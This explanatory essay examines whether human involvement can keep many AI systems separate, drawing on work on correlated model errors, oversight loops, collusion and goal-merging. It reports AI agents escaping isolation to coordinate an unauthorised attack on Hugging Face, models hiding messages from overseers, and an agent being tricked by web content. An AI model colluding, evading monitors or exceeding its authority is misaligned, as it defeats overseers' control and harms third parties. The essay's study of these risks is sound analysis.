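# Human involvement as an anchor for decentralised AI

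## The claim that people can keep AI decentralised

Decentralised AI consists of many AI systems that have separate owners and make separate decisions, with no system controlling the rest. People who favour it usually fear what a single system, or the company or government controlling it, could do with its power. A separate worry is that the systems may not stay independent, because they can copy one another and exchange messages far faster than people can follow. One proposed remedy is to tie the systems to the judgement of many separate people, whose differences would keep the systems distinct.

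Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, made this claim in San Francisco on 10 March 2025. KryptoPlanet's programme for its *Open Source AI Summit SF* lists a 25-minute fireside chat on AI safety and alignment between him and Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR. According to the news site Cointelegraph, Buterin told the audience that AIs connected to one another might "just agree to merge and become a single thing". He argued that keeping AI decentralised would therefore require tying it to something "natively decentralized", and that humans come closest to that. "Natively" presumably means that nobody has to engineer the separation, because each person already has a body, a memory and interests of their own.

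Buterin made the remark in a short public conversation, so most of the reasoning behind it has to come from what he wrote and said before and afterwards. A year later, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) asked for AI built to work with its user, "a bicycle for the mind" rather than a car in which the passenger goes to sleep. The month before, he had been harsher in his reply to a developer who had built an agent meant to earn money, improve itself and replicate without people. ForkLog reported his warning that, as AI grows powerful enough to be dangerous, such projects raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome".

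### Earlier versions of the idea

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, set out the classic vision of partnership between people and computers in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. Licklider had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up or plotting graphs. His argument was about productivity, not about keeping power dispersed. He also thought the partnership might be temporary, lasting ten years or five hundred, before machines did the thinking alone.

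Buterin's essay "My techno-optimism" added a political argument in November 2023. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes its central passages at length and comments on them. Buterin noted that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and feared that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, hold down an entire country. Rulers have so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and an army of robots would remove that check. His alternative, "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration), was to speed up the technologies that help people protect themselves without handing control to a small group. CryptoSlate highlighted another part of the essay, in which humans and AI collaborate and may eventually merge.

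### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for people as an anchor has these steps:

1. Many AI systems do not stay many by themselves.
2. People are a diverse and independent population.
3. People's input can be made to govern AI systems.
4. Governing AI systems in this way makes them safer.
5. The arrangement survives competition from AI systems that do without people.

How the argument fails depends on which premise is false. If AI systems stay separate without help, nobody needs the anchor. If people mostly think alike, or mostly repeat what their assistants tell them, tying AI systems to people won't keep the systems different from each other. If human input doesn't change what the systems do, it can't anchor them. And if the arrangement loses to faster rivals, it protects people only until those rivals arrive.

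The step from decentralisation to safety is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like a consequence of the three before it, but it doesn't follow from them. If a thousand owners each controlled an independent assistant, one of them could still direct his to do something terrible. A single, well-guarded system might in principle be safe despite being wholly centralised. Buterin's premise is more plausible given the danger he has in mind. In the 2023 essay he complained of plans to save the world by giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". If that concentration of power is itself a large part of the danger, dispersing it provides some safety by definition. Protection against accidents, misuse and machines with bad goals needs further argument.

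Buterin gave an argument against his own position when he wrote in the same essay that, where there is any competition, civilisations in which humans take a back seat would outperform those that insist on human control. Nielsen found this plausible but too sweeping, and pointed to chess, where computers are vastly stronger but people still hold the world championship. However, chess has organisers who can keep computers out of the tournament, while few markets and no wars have anyone who can do the same.

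### Three things "decentralised" can mean

Much of the disagreement about decentralisation comes from people measuring different things. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022), a study of blockchain-based organisations, restates three types of decentralisation that Buterin distinguished in 2017. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many computers make up a system, political decentralisation how many people or organisations control those computers, and logical decentralisation whether the interface and data structures form one object or many. A public blockchain is architecturally and politically decentralised because it runs on many computers under many owners, but it is logically centralised because those computers all maintain a single shared ledger.

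If a thousand households each had an AI assistant running the same vendor's model on a machine at home, the arrangement would be architecturally decentralised, because one machine could break without stopping the others. It would also be logically decentralised, more so than a blockchain, because each assistant would keep its own record of one family's calendar and habits, with no common ledger.

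Politically, the system is only partly decentralised. Each household owns its box and can unplug it, but the vendor writes the model and sends out the updates, so changing one file can change how all thousand assistants behave overnight. If the vendor instead runs the model in its own data centre, as is common today, the architecture is centralised too, and each family has only an account.

Yahya (2018), in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, argued that "decentralisation" should be used only in its political sense, because engineers already have better terms for the others. An investor writing about blockchain networks, he defined it as the degree to which power over a network is spread across a large, representative base of "independent human actors". He divided that power among four roles: gatekeepers decide who may take part, enforcers run the code, architects change the rules and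 profiteers collect the gains. In the thousand homes, the families run the code and the vendor fills the other three roles. Yahya thought the architect's role was in many ways the most important, because its holder can so easily use it to gain the others.

A recent attempt at a formal definition leads to the same verdict by another road. For Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, the bare statement that a system is decentralised is incomplete until someone declares in respect of what. Judged by who owns the hardware, the households have a thousand centres; judged by who has authority over the model, they have one. The authors' own example is federated learning, a training method in which many devices learn from their own data and send the results to a central server for merging. Machine-learning researchers often call this decentralised because the data stay put,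 although every device depends on that one server. (Szeląg and his co-authors call the declared respect, such as ownership or authority, an "anchor". In the argument about people and AI the word has a different meaning, given below.)

None of these counts measures a further kind of unity, the tendency of the assistants to make the same mistakes. If the vendor went bankrupt and its update servers shut down, no outsider could change the assistants, and every household would have full control over its own. But the assistants would still be a thousand copies of one model, with the same blind spots, so if one got a question wrong, the others would tend to get it wrong too. This is called error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same questions in the same direction, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When it is close to 1, a thousand opinions are worth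 little more than one. Buterin seems to have had something like this in mind in 2026 when he described the present supply of models as "at most like twenty of them that really are more like three".

His worry about AIs becoming one thing therefore covers at least two processes. In the version he gave at the summit, separate systems agree to merge. In the later version, no agreement is involved, because the systems come from so few models and share so much data that they were never very separate. The thousand households are exposed to the second process from the day they plug the boxes in. The families could make their assistants differ if they instruct and correct them rather than leave the default settings on.

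### What an anchor is for

In this argument, an anchor is something outside the AI systems that designers tie the systems' behaviour to, and that the systems cannot easily change or copy. A second AI model makes a poor anchor if the first can copy or persuade it. People are hard to copy, but it is less certain that they are hard to change, since an assistant that advises someone all day has many opportunities to shape what that person thinks.

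Buterin's proposal gives people two jobs, correcting errors and restraining power. They are best considered separately because they require different qualities. To correct errors, a person has to know something the AI has missed. A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a scan is useful only if she is right in a fair share of the cases where the AI is wrong. Skill alone isn't enough for this if she makes the same mistakes as the AI.

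People can restrain power by refusing to cooperate, even without superior knowledge or skill. A soldier who will not fire on a crowd may know less about the situation than his commander and be a worse strategist than any machine. His refusal matters because the order cannot be carried out without people like him. He needs the standing to refuse and some protection from punishment or instant replacement. It also helps if there are many like him, since a ruler can bribe or threaten one person far more easily than ten thousand.

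Evidence that people fix an AI's mistakes is not evidence that they can restrain its owner, or vice versa. An expert adviser whom nobody has to obey may correct many errors without restraining anyone, while a crowd of poorly informed people with vetoes may restrain a government very well without improving its decisions.

An essay on HackerNoon makes a related claim that is almost entirely about error correction. It argues that any system that learns from its own output loses some information with each copy unless correction comes from outside. This correction works best when its sources are uncorrelated, because inputs that agree with one another expose no blind spots. People are currently the best large-scale source of such correction, so AI developers have a practical interest in keeping people diverse, independent and capable of real judgement. The essay ends by proposing that large deliberating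 assemblies, drawn as statistically representative samples of humanity, guide AI systems.

The argument is attractive because it would give AI builders a selfish reason to want a free and varied public, but it is mostly assertion. The essay moves from biology to machine learning by analogy, does not measure how much human correction adds, and limits its key claim about people to "at present". It does concede that a homogenised population would give a weak, correlated signal, so the argument depends on a diversity that has to be checked and maintained. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) raises a similar concern in discussing over-reliance on automated systems and the value of continuing to think for oneself.

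### In, on and over the loop

"Human involvement" can mean anything from approving each action to reading a quarterly report. Three phrases describe the main levels of involvement, though fields use them differently. An AI agent that pays a small company's bills can serve as an example.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, so no payment goes out until the bookkeeper approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the agent pays as it goes while the bookkeeper watches and can freeze the account. With a human *over* the loop, the owner sets a budget and a list of suppliers, then reviews the overall results at the end of the month. In each case, the overseer is the person whose job is to check the AI system and correct or stop it.

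Oversight takes less attention when the person is further from individual decisions. If the agent makes 500 payments a day and each takes half a minute to approve, the bookkeeper in the loop spends more than four hours a day on approvals. The owner over the loop may spend an hour a month, but may learn of a fraud three weeks late.

Real designs mix the positions. Buterin warned in 2026 that something on the internet might trick an agent holding a user's private key, the secret code that controls a crypto account, even if the agent's only instruction was to pay for coffee. He wanted users to limit an agent's authority by deciding which actions it may take alone, which require human confirmation and which might require confirmation from an independent model. The last option uses a second model as the check, which helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

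None of the three phrases specifies how many people must be involved. If a single employee at the vendor approves every update to all thousand household assistants, there is a human in the loop in the strictest sense. That employee may catch mistakes, but the arrangement is as centralised as it would be without the approval. Buterin's purpose requires many people in the loop who answer to different interests, and a regulation that requires only "a human in the loop" does not ensure this.

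### Collaboration, oversight and a quarrel over words

In all the positions around the loop, a person oversees the machine by checking what it produces or the process it uses. In human-AI collaboration, the term Buterin favours, the person and the AI each supply part of the thinking. An editor who only approves an AI's finished article is overseeing, but she is collaborating if she supplies the argument, lets the AI find counterexamples and then rewrites the argument. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) similarly distinguishes interactions in which the AI is in charge from those in which it is an equal partner.

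The difference matters in practice for the anchor argument because a person who only checks output comes in after the AI has framed the question and picked the options. A collaborator contributes ideas from the start, which gives human variety more chances to shape the work. Buterin wants software that lets a user keep redirecting an AI while it works, and better tools for ordinary people to fine-tune models (adjust them with further training). He has also sketched designs with AI as the engine and people as the steering wheel, in which people's role is more to set goals than to share the work.

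Some researchers reject the word "collaboration". Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, compares combining people and AI into a team to mixing oil with water, and blames the technology industry's fondness for terms like "copilot" and "teammate". Sarkar (2023) made the fullest objection earlier, in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, arguing that AI is a tool and that nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer. He granted that the metaphor is a well-meant reply to stories of automation putting people out of work, but thought that it gives the machine credit for what other people did.

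Sarkar reasoned that ordinary software has two parties to credit, the maker of the tool and its user. AI adds a third, the workers who label the training data, and he argued that talk of a human-AI partnership hides them. He cited a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers paid less than two dollars an hour had trained the toxicity filters behind ChatGPT. He described apparent collaboration with a machine as collaboration between humans, "distanced and disguised".

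Parts of Sarkar's argument are out of date. It relied on the fact that language models at the time learned only from text, which he expected to change and which has changed. The comparison with a hammer also fits less well for an agent that plans and carries out a week's work. Buterin could accept that AI is a tool without weakening his own argument much, since a bicycle is also a tool. His argument depends on people doing part of the thinking, whether or not the AI that does the rest is called a tool.

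The labellers are a harder problem for him, because they show that an AI system can contain a lot of human judgement without being controlled by the people who supplied it. Sarkar described interviews in which AI developers discussed the field workers who labelled their data, among them radiologists, farmers and wildlife patrollers. The developers called these workers "corrupt", "lazy" and "non-compliant", and responded with surveillance and incentives to get cleaner data from them. The workers were a varied group and many were experts, but the firms decided what to do with their input.

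## Whether many AI systems can end up acting as one

The anchor argument depends on the premise that many AI systems do not stay separate by themselves. They might make the same mistakes, so that a second system's opinion adds little to the first's. They might coordinate their actions, with or without instructions to do so. They might also give up their separate goals for a joint one, which is closest to Buterin's description of AIs that agree to merge. Researchers have measured shared mistakes many times and documented some cases of coordination, but the merging of goals is still almost entirely theoretical.

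### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both get them right, so plain agreement reveals little about how alike they are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They took the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, the pairs did so 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the pairs picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

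The chance rate is a low bar, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Examiners write them to mislead, and students who had never met would also often choose the same ones. The figure of 60 per cent therefore partly reflects how the questions were written. The questions could also explain part of the link with accuracy, since a very accurate model makes few errors, and many of those will be on trick questions or on questions where the official answer is wrong.

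Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them independently and at random. Any competent recruiter would presumably have rejected some of those applicants, but applying to 20 firms still gave them much less than 20 separate chances.

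A shared blind spot matters even more when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity for this purpose. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest excess possible. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. A pair with the same accuracy that matched on 91 per cent would have half of the possible excess, a score of 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option.

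Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the marked models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, against 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, which weakens the case for expecting better models to be better at auditing one another.

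Measurements on models released in 2026 fit that trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the usual formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. To test whether the leading models were just failing on the same hard cases, Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did. The correlation among the leading models was almost unchanged on this test. They could not identify the cause of the correlation.

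*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt models from common bases and evaluate them with the same tests. Buyers who take one model from each of three companies may therefore get much less variety than they expect.

Models from the same company tend to share somewhat more errors than models from different companies, though the difference varies from test to test. In the Stanford data, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer added only 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models made the same error. In the larger set it added nearly 7. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mixture of tests and found error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder test the correlations were 0.40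 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and three of Google's Gemini models had 0.40 among themselves.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, call such labels weak proxies for independence, based on the two 2025 papers by Kim's and Goel's groups. To find a better guide, they collected about 190,000 responses to open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file-compression program in pairs. If one model's text helps the program shorten another's, the two texts share patterns. After correcting for how often each character occurred, they found that models with fewer patterns in common also tended to share fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The correlation was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22)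 but had the same direction on all ten tests. A designer who wants models that fail differently would therefore do better to measure how much their outputs differ than to rely on the labels.

Independence alone is not enough, however. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared hardly any errors with five small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download (the average correlation was 0.07). But these small models chose the better response only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and some of their independence was just noise. Adding them to six leading models doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent achieved by three leading models from competing companies. Independence would not be enough for a human judge either, if that judge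 made errors very often.

#### When every model fails at once

Averages over pairs can hide the most dangerous case, in which no system gets the answer right. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3 and 8 per cent. Faults in the answer key could also account for some of them, since they would make every model appear wrong. If the excess is real, all the models share blind spots that comparing them two at a time would not reveal.

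A majority vote among AI models doesn't fix errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote can't distinguish a widely shared error from a correct answer.

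Something outside the panel has to supply that. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which judges go wrong together. This supports part of the case for an anchor, since comparing models' answers won't reveal a mistake they share, but it doesn't show that the anchor has to be people. A laboratory experiment, the text of a statute or a program that checks proofs could serve as the anchor for questions it can settle. The case for people is stronger where no such test exists, provided that their errors differ from the models'. There is some sign of this in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three AI models, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

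#### Is sameness bad in itself?

When decision-makers across a whole field rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative a single firm has. Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they think that considerations of personal agency count both for and against it.

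Their subject is how algorithms treat applicants for jobs and loans, or defendants in court. A single good algorithm may well serve these people better than a dozen bad ones. In the anchor argument, AI systems also have to monitor each other, and sameness is a defect for that purpose even if each system is excellent at its own work.

Still, many AI systems can make the same mistakes without becoming one agent. To be unified in a way that would let them take power, they would have to act together.

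### Coordinated conduct

Programs can coordinate without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices as competing sellers. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. This can happen when sellers deal repeatedly, see each other's prices and can respond to a price cut by cutting their own.

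Those programs served their owners well at the expense of the simulated customers. Buterin fears a different kind of collusion, in which AI systems coordinate against the interests of the people they serve. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* summarises two findings on language models that bear on how easily this might start. Ashery and colleagues (2025) showed that populations of interacting models settle on common conventions with no one in charge. Ballestero and colleagues (2026) had models and people play games that rewarded players for choosing differently. The people varied their choices, but the models kept making similar ones even though this reduced their rewards. Such models may easily converge on a plan without discussing it and have difficulty acting independently.

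*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which the AI shippers all showed an extreme preference for the same carriers on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings responded to the shippers' choices, and their shared preferences led to lasting concentration only under some market rules.

A much larger case of coordination occurred outside any simulation in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not authorised the messages or the attack.

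The independent account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. This was a short time to understand so many agents, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. METR states that OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

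The incident shows that a developer can put barriers between its agents and still be wrong about whether they are separate. It also shows that large numbers are no safeguard by themselves, since more than a thousand agents could still organise, and their numbers gave them a workforce. They were not quite a single actor, because some 500 of those on the message board did not join the attack, but the 700 that did would be enough for most purposes.

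But these were all OpenAI's agents. Systems with so much training in common are likely to interpret each other's messages the same way and come up with similar plans. They were also working on the same kind of test, so they shared an aim before they exchanged any messages. Agents from rival companies would more often have conflicting instructions and owners who lose money if their agent helps a competitor's. We can't tell from the incident whether those differences would have prevented the coordination or only slowed it down. The high error correlations between companies are a reason not to rely on those differences, though agents that make similar mistakes on a test may not trust each other or have the same goals.

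The case is most relevant to situations like the thousand households that all run one vendor's assistant. If those assistants could communicate with one another, they would be much more like OpenAI's agents than like a thousand strangers.

### Joined goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and others on the discussion forum LessWrong have argued that advanced AI systems could go beyond coordinating and merge their goals. Unlike a person, a program might be able to prove that it will keep a promise by letting another program inspect its code. Two agents that could verify each other's commitments in this way would both gain, they argue, by replacing their separate goals with a weighted sum of the two.

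Suppose system A cares only about how many ships there are, and system B only about how many bridges. Each controls ten plots of land. Each of A's plots can yield either three bridges or one ship, and each of B's can yield either three ships or one bridge. They could agree that A will build bridges for B and B will build ships for A.

| What the systems do | Ships | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goal | 10 | 10 |
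| Both keep the bargain | 30 | 30 |
| A cheats, B keeps the bargain | 40 | 0 |
| B cheats, A keeps the bargain | 0 | 40 |

The bargain triples what each of them gets. But whatever B does, A gets ten more ships by cheating, and B likewise gets ten more bridges. Without trust or enforcement, they will both cheat and end up with ten each.

Now suppose each system rewrites its goal as the total of ships plus bridges and proves to the other that it has done so. Each of A's plots can add either three bridges or one ship to the total, so A's own goal now favours building bridges. B builds ships for the same reason. Neither has any motive to cheat, and both are three times better off by their old goals.

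The weights need not be equal. If the joint goal values a ship at w and a bridge at 1 − w, A's plots go to bridges when 3(1 − w) is greater than w, that is, when w is below 3/4. B's plots go to ships when 3w is greater than 1 − w, that is, when w is above 1/4. If w is between 1/4 and 3/4, the outcome is 30 ships and 30 bridges. If w is above 3/4, all the land goes to ships and B gets no bridges, so B would do better to refuse.

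The point generalises if the two systems can also mix plans, for instance by drawing lots. If a plan isn't the best one under any weighting of their two goals, both systems would then prefer some other plan. Two systems that never pass up such improvements will behave as if they were one system with one goal. This is a sound result from ordinary welfare economics, but it is doubtful whether real AI systems meet its conditions.

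Proof is the hardest of them. At present nobody can reliably work out a language model's goal from the billions of numbers that make it up. Even if A could show B a file with the right goal in it, A would still need to prove that this file was the one running and that no copy with the old goal existed elsewhere. Idowu and colleagues mention copying as an obstacle to punishing AI agents, because a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and relaunch it as a new one. Copying makes it just as hard for agents to rely on each other's promises. A and B might get round this problem by building a third system together and handing their land over to it, since a hidden copy that controls nothing can do little harm. They would then have to trust their joint inspection of the new system.

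The example also gives A and B fixed goals that they can express as quantities. Today's assistants mostly act on their users' instructions, and it is unclear whether they have lasting goals of their own that could be combined in a sum. They also own no land. A household assistant that pledged the family's savings to a joint project would be giving away money that wasn't its own, and the family could shut it down if they noticed in time. If the family had agreed, the pledge would be an ordinary contract.

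People capture gains like these every day through contracts, without merging their goals, which is a further reason to doubt that AI systems would merge theirs. Courts enforce agreements, and a firm that cheats loses later business. Merging goals works better than a contract only where enforcement is weak or slow, as it might be between autonomous systems that deal with each other in seconds and across borders. A fixed weighting of goals also suits parties poorly when they disagree about the facts, since each would rather bet on its own forecasts. Similar training would make a merger between AI systems easier, because they would be likely to have similar expectations.

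These points make it unlikely that present assistants will merge in this sense, but they do not rule out a merger among future systems with stable goals, their own resources and better means of inspection. People outside the agreement would have the most to fear from such a merger, because the joint goal would not take them into account. Even if A and B served their owners faithfully, the result could resemble a cartel that satisfies both owners and leaves everyone else worse off.

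### Keeping systems apart

In the merger argument, AI systems are free to meet and negotiate. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects that designers decide whether the systems meet at all. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints a section of an earlier report, he claims that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided". He lists conditions that help collusion, including small numbers of actors, similarity between them, free communication, repeated decisions that others can observe, and tolerance for defectors. Designers can aim for the opposite of each. They can have many different systems propose answers and others criticise those answers, limit which systems can communicate, and have each system answer one question at a time with no memory of the last. Since any one critic might expose a deceptive answer, a conspiracy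 would have to include them all.

Drexler adds that these choices also make engineering sense, because competing proposals and varied critics produce better answers. That makes his case stronger than a plea for caution, which competitors could ignore.

The July incident is consistent with Drexler's list. OpenAI's agents were similar, they could communicate once they had found a channel, they worked over many steps, and 700 could proceed without the rest. But the incident casts doubt on the word "readily", because OpenAI tried to constrain communication and failed. Commercial products are also moving away from the systems Drexler had in mind, since customers buy agents for their ability to remember, act over long periods and talk to other agents.

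Drexler's design can also fail without collusion. If a proposer and its critics share a blind spot, a wrong answer passes every check. Drexler asks for diversity to prevent collusion, but the differences he mentions, in histories and objectives, don't guarantee that the systems will make different errors. Someone would have to measure separately how much their errors overlap.

Changing the population can also break up coordination. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile-phone market, where three companies had tacitly agreed not to offer cheap plans. In 2012 a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market. It was an outsider with different interests, and its entry made the arrangement unprofitable, so the three soon launched low-cost brands of their own. The parallel for AI would be a market in which new and different systems keep arriving, though a newcomer running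 a slightly modified copy of an incumbent's model would hardly count as an outsider.

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting other methods from competition authorities. Leniency programmes set the members of a cartel against each other by sparing the first to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An AI platform could likewise exempt the first agent to report a collusive pattern from penalties, or run agents that are rewarded only for exposing one. Sealed bids also help, because a conspirator can undercut the others without them noticing in time to retaliate.

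Large penalties nearly eliminated collusion in a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), which Idowu and colleagues describe. The simulated pricing programs reliably learned to collude, but collusion fell as the experimenters raised the penalty for pricing above the market average. Prices are easy to observe, however, and a high price in that market was a reasonable sign of wrongdoing. With language models, an overseer might have to judge whether two agents exchanging long messages are cooperating usefully or colluding, and Idowu and colleagues cite research in which models hid secret messages in ordinary text. Too strict a rule would also stop agents from cooperating where their users want them to.

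Nearly all these measures require someone with the authority to monitor, fine or exclude any agent in the market, which fits poorly with a network that is supposed to have no centre. In human markets this authority is a public body that courts and legislatures can overrule, but on an AI platform it could be the vendor whose own models are among the agents being monitored.

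## Whether people are a diverse and independent population

People read the same news, learn from similar textbooks and fall for the same tricks, even if they are separate by nature, as Buterin supposes. The more their mistakes overlap, the less a crowd gains from its numbers, and there is a standard way to calculate that gain.

### What independence does for a crowd

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability, and one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if this probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and adding enough of them makes it almost certain to be right. If the probability is below one half, adding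 enough voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation for 101 voters gives about 98 per cent.

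Multiplying the voters' probabilities of being right assumes that the voters are independent. Two voters are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 only if the second is no more or less likely to be right when the first is. If all 101 voters copy the same neighbour, the majority is right exactly as often as the neighbour.

Independence can fail even if the voters never meet. Suppose two thirds of the questions are ordinary ones, which each voter gets right 75 per cent of the time, and one third are trick questions, which each voter gets right only 30 per cent of the time. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 101 voters will almost always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the trick questions, so it is right only about 67 per cent of the time. Adding more voters like these wouldn't improve this, but adding a different kind of judge could, if the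 trick questions didn't fool it too.

Scott Page, an American social scientist, popularised a similar result for numerical estimates, the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − diversity of their estimates

The crowd's error is the distance between its average estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates around that average. For example, if three people guess that a jar of 100 sweets holds 80, 110 and 125, their average guess is 105 and the crowd's squared error is 25. The members' own squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared differences between their guesses and 105 are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350, so the diversity is 350. Subtracting the diversity from the members' average squared error gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

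The equation is true of any set of guesses, independent or not, but independence matters for predicting how well a crowd will do before anyone has counted the sweets. If people's errors are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, so diversity will cancel most of the average error. If the jar has a false bottom that misleads everyone, the guesses will cluster around the wrong number and most of the error will remain. Adding diversity can also make a crowd less accurate. For example, a fourth person who guessed 300 would add a lot of diversity but even more error.

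### How many judges a crowd is worth

The effective number of judges puts a figure on the loss from shared mistakes. Suppose *n* judges each make errors that average zero and have variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of *s*², one for each judge, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², two for each pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the crowd's average:

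*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* fully independent judges, the variance would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Unless *r* is 0, the effective number approaches 1/*r* as the crowd grows, and it can never go higher.

| Error correlation | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
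| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The first three rows cover the range that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites as typical for people, and the last row is its figure for three AI models. By these figures, people are far more diverse than models, but much less diverse than the size of the population suggests. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people provide nearly all the independent judgement that eight billion would.

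Finding people who make different mistakes would help more. The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of judges, which needn't be true. Ten communities with a correlation of 0.2 inside each and none between them could together be worth up to 50 independent judges. The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out any bias that all members of a community share, which averaging their judgments can't remove.

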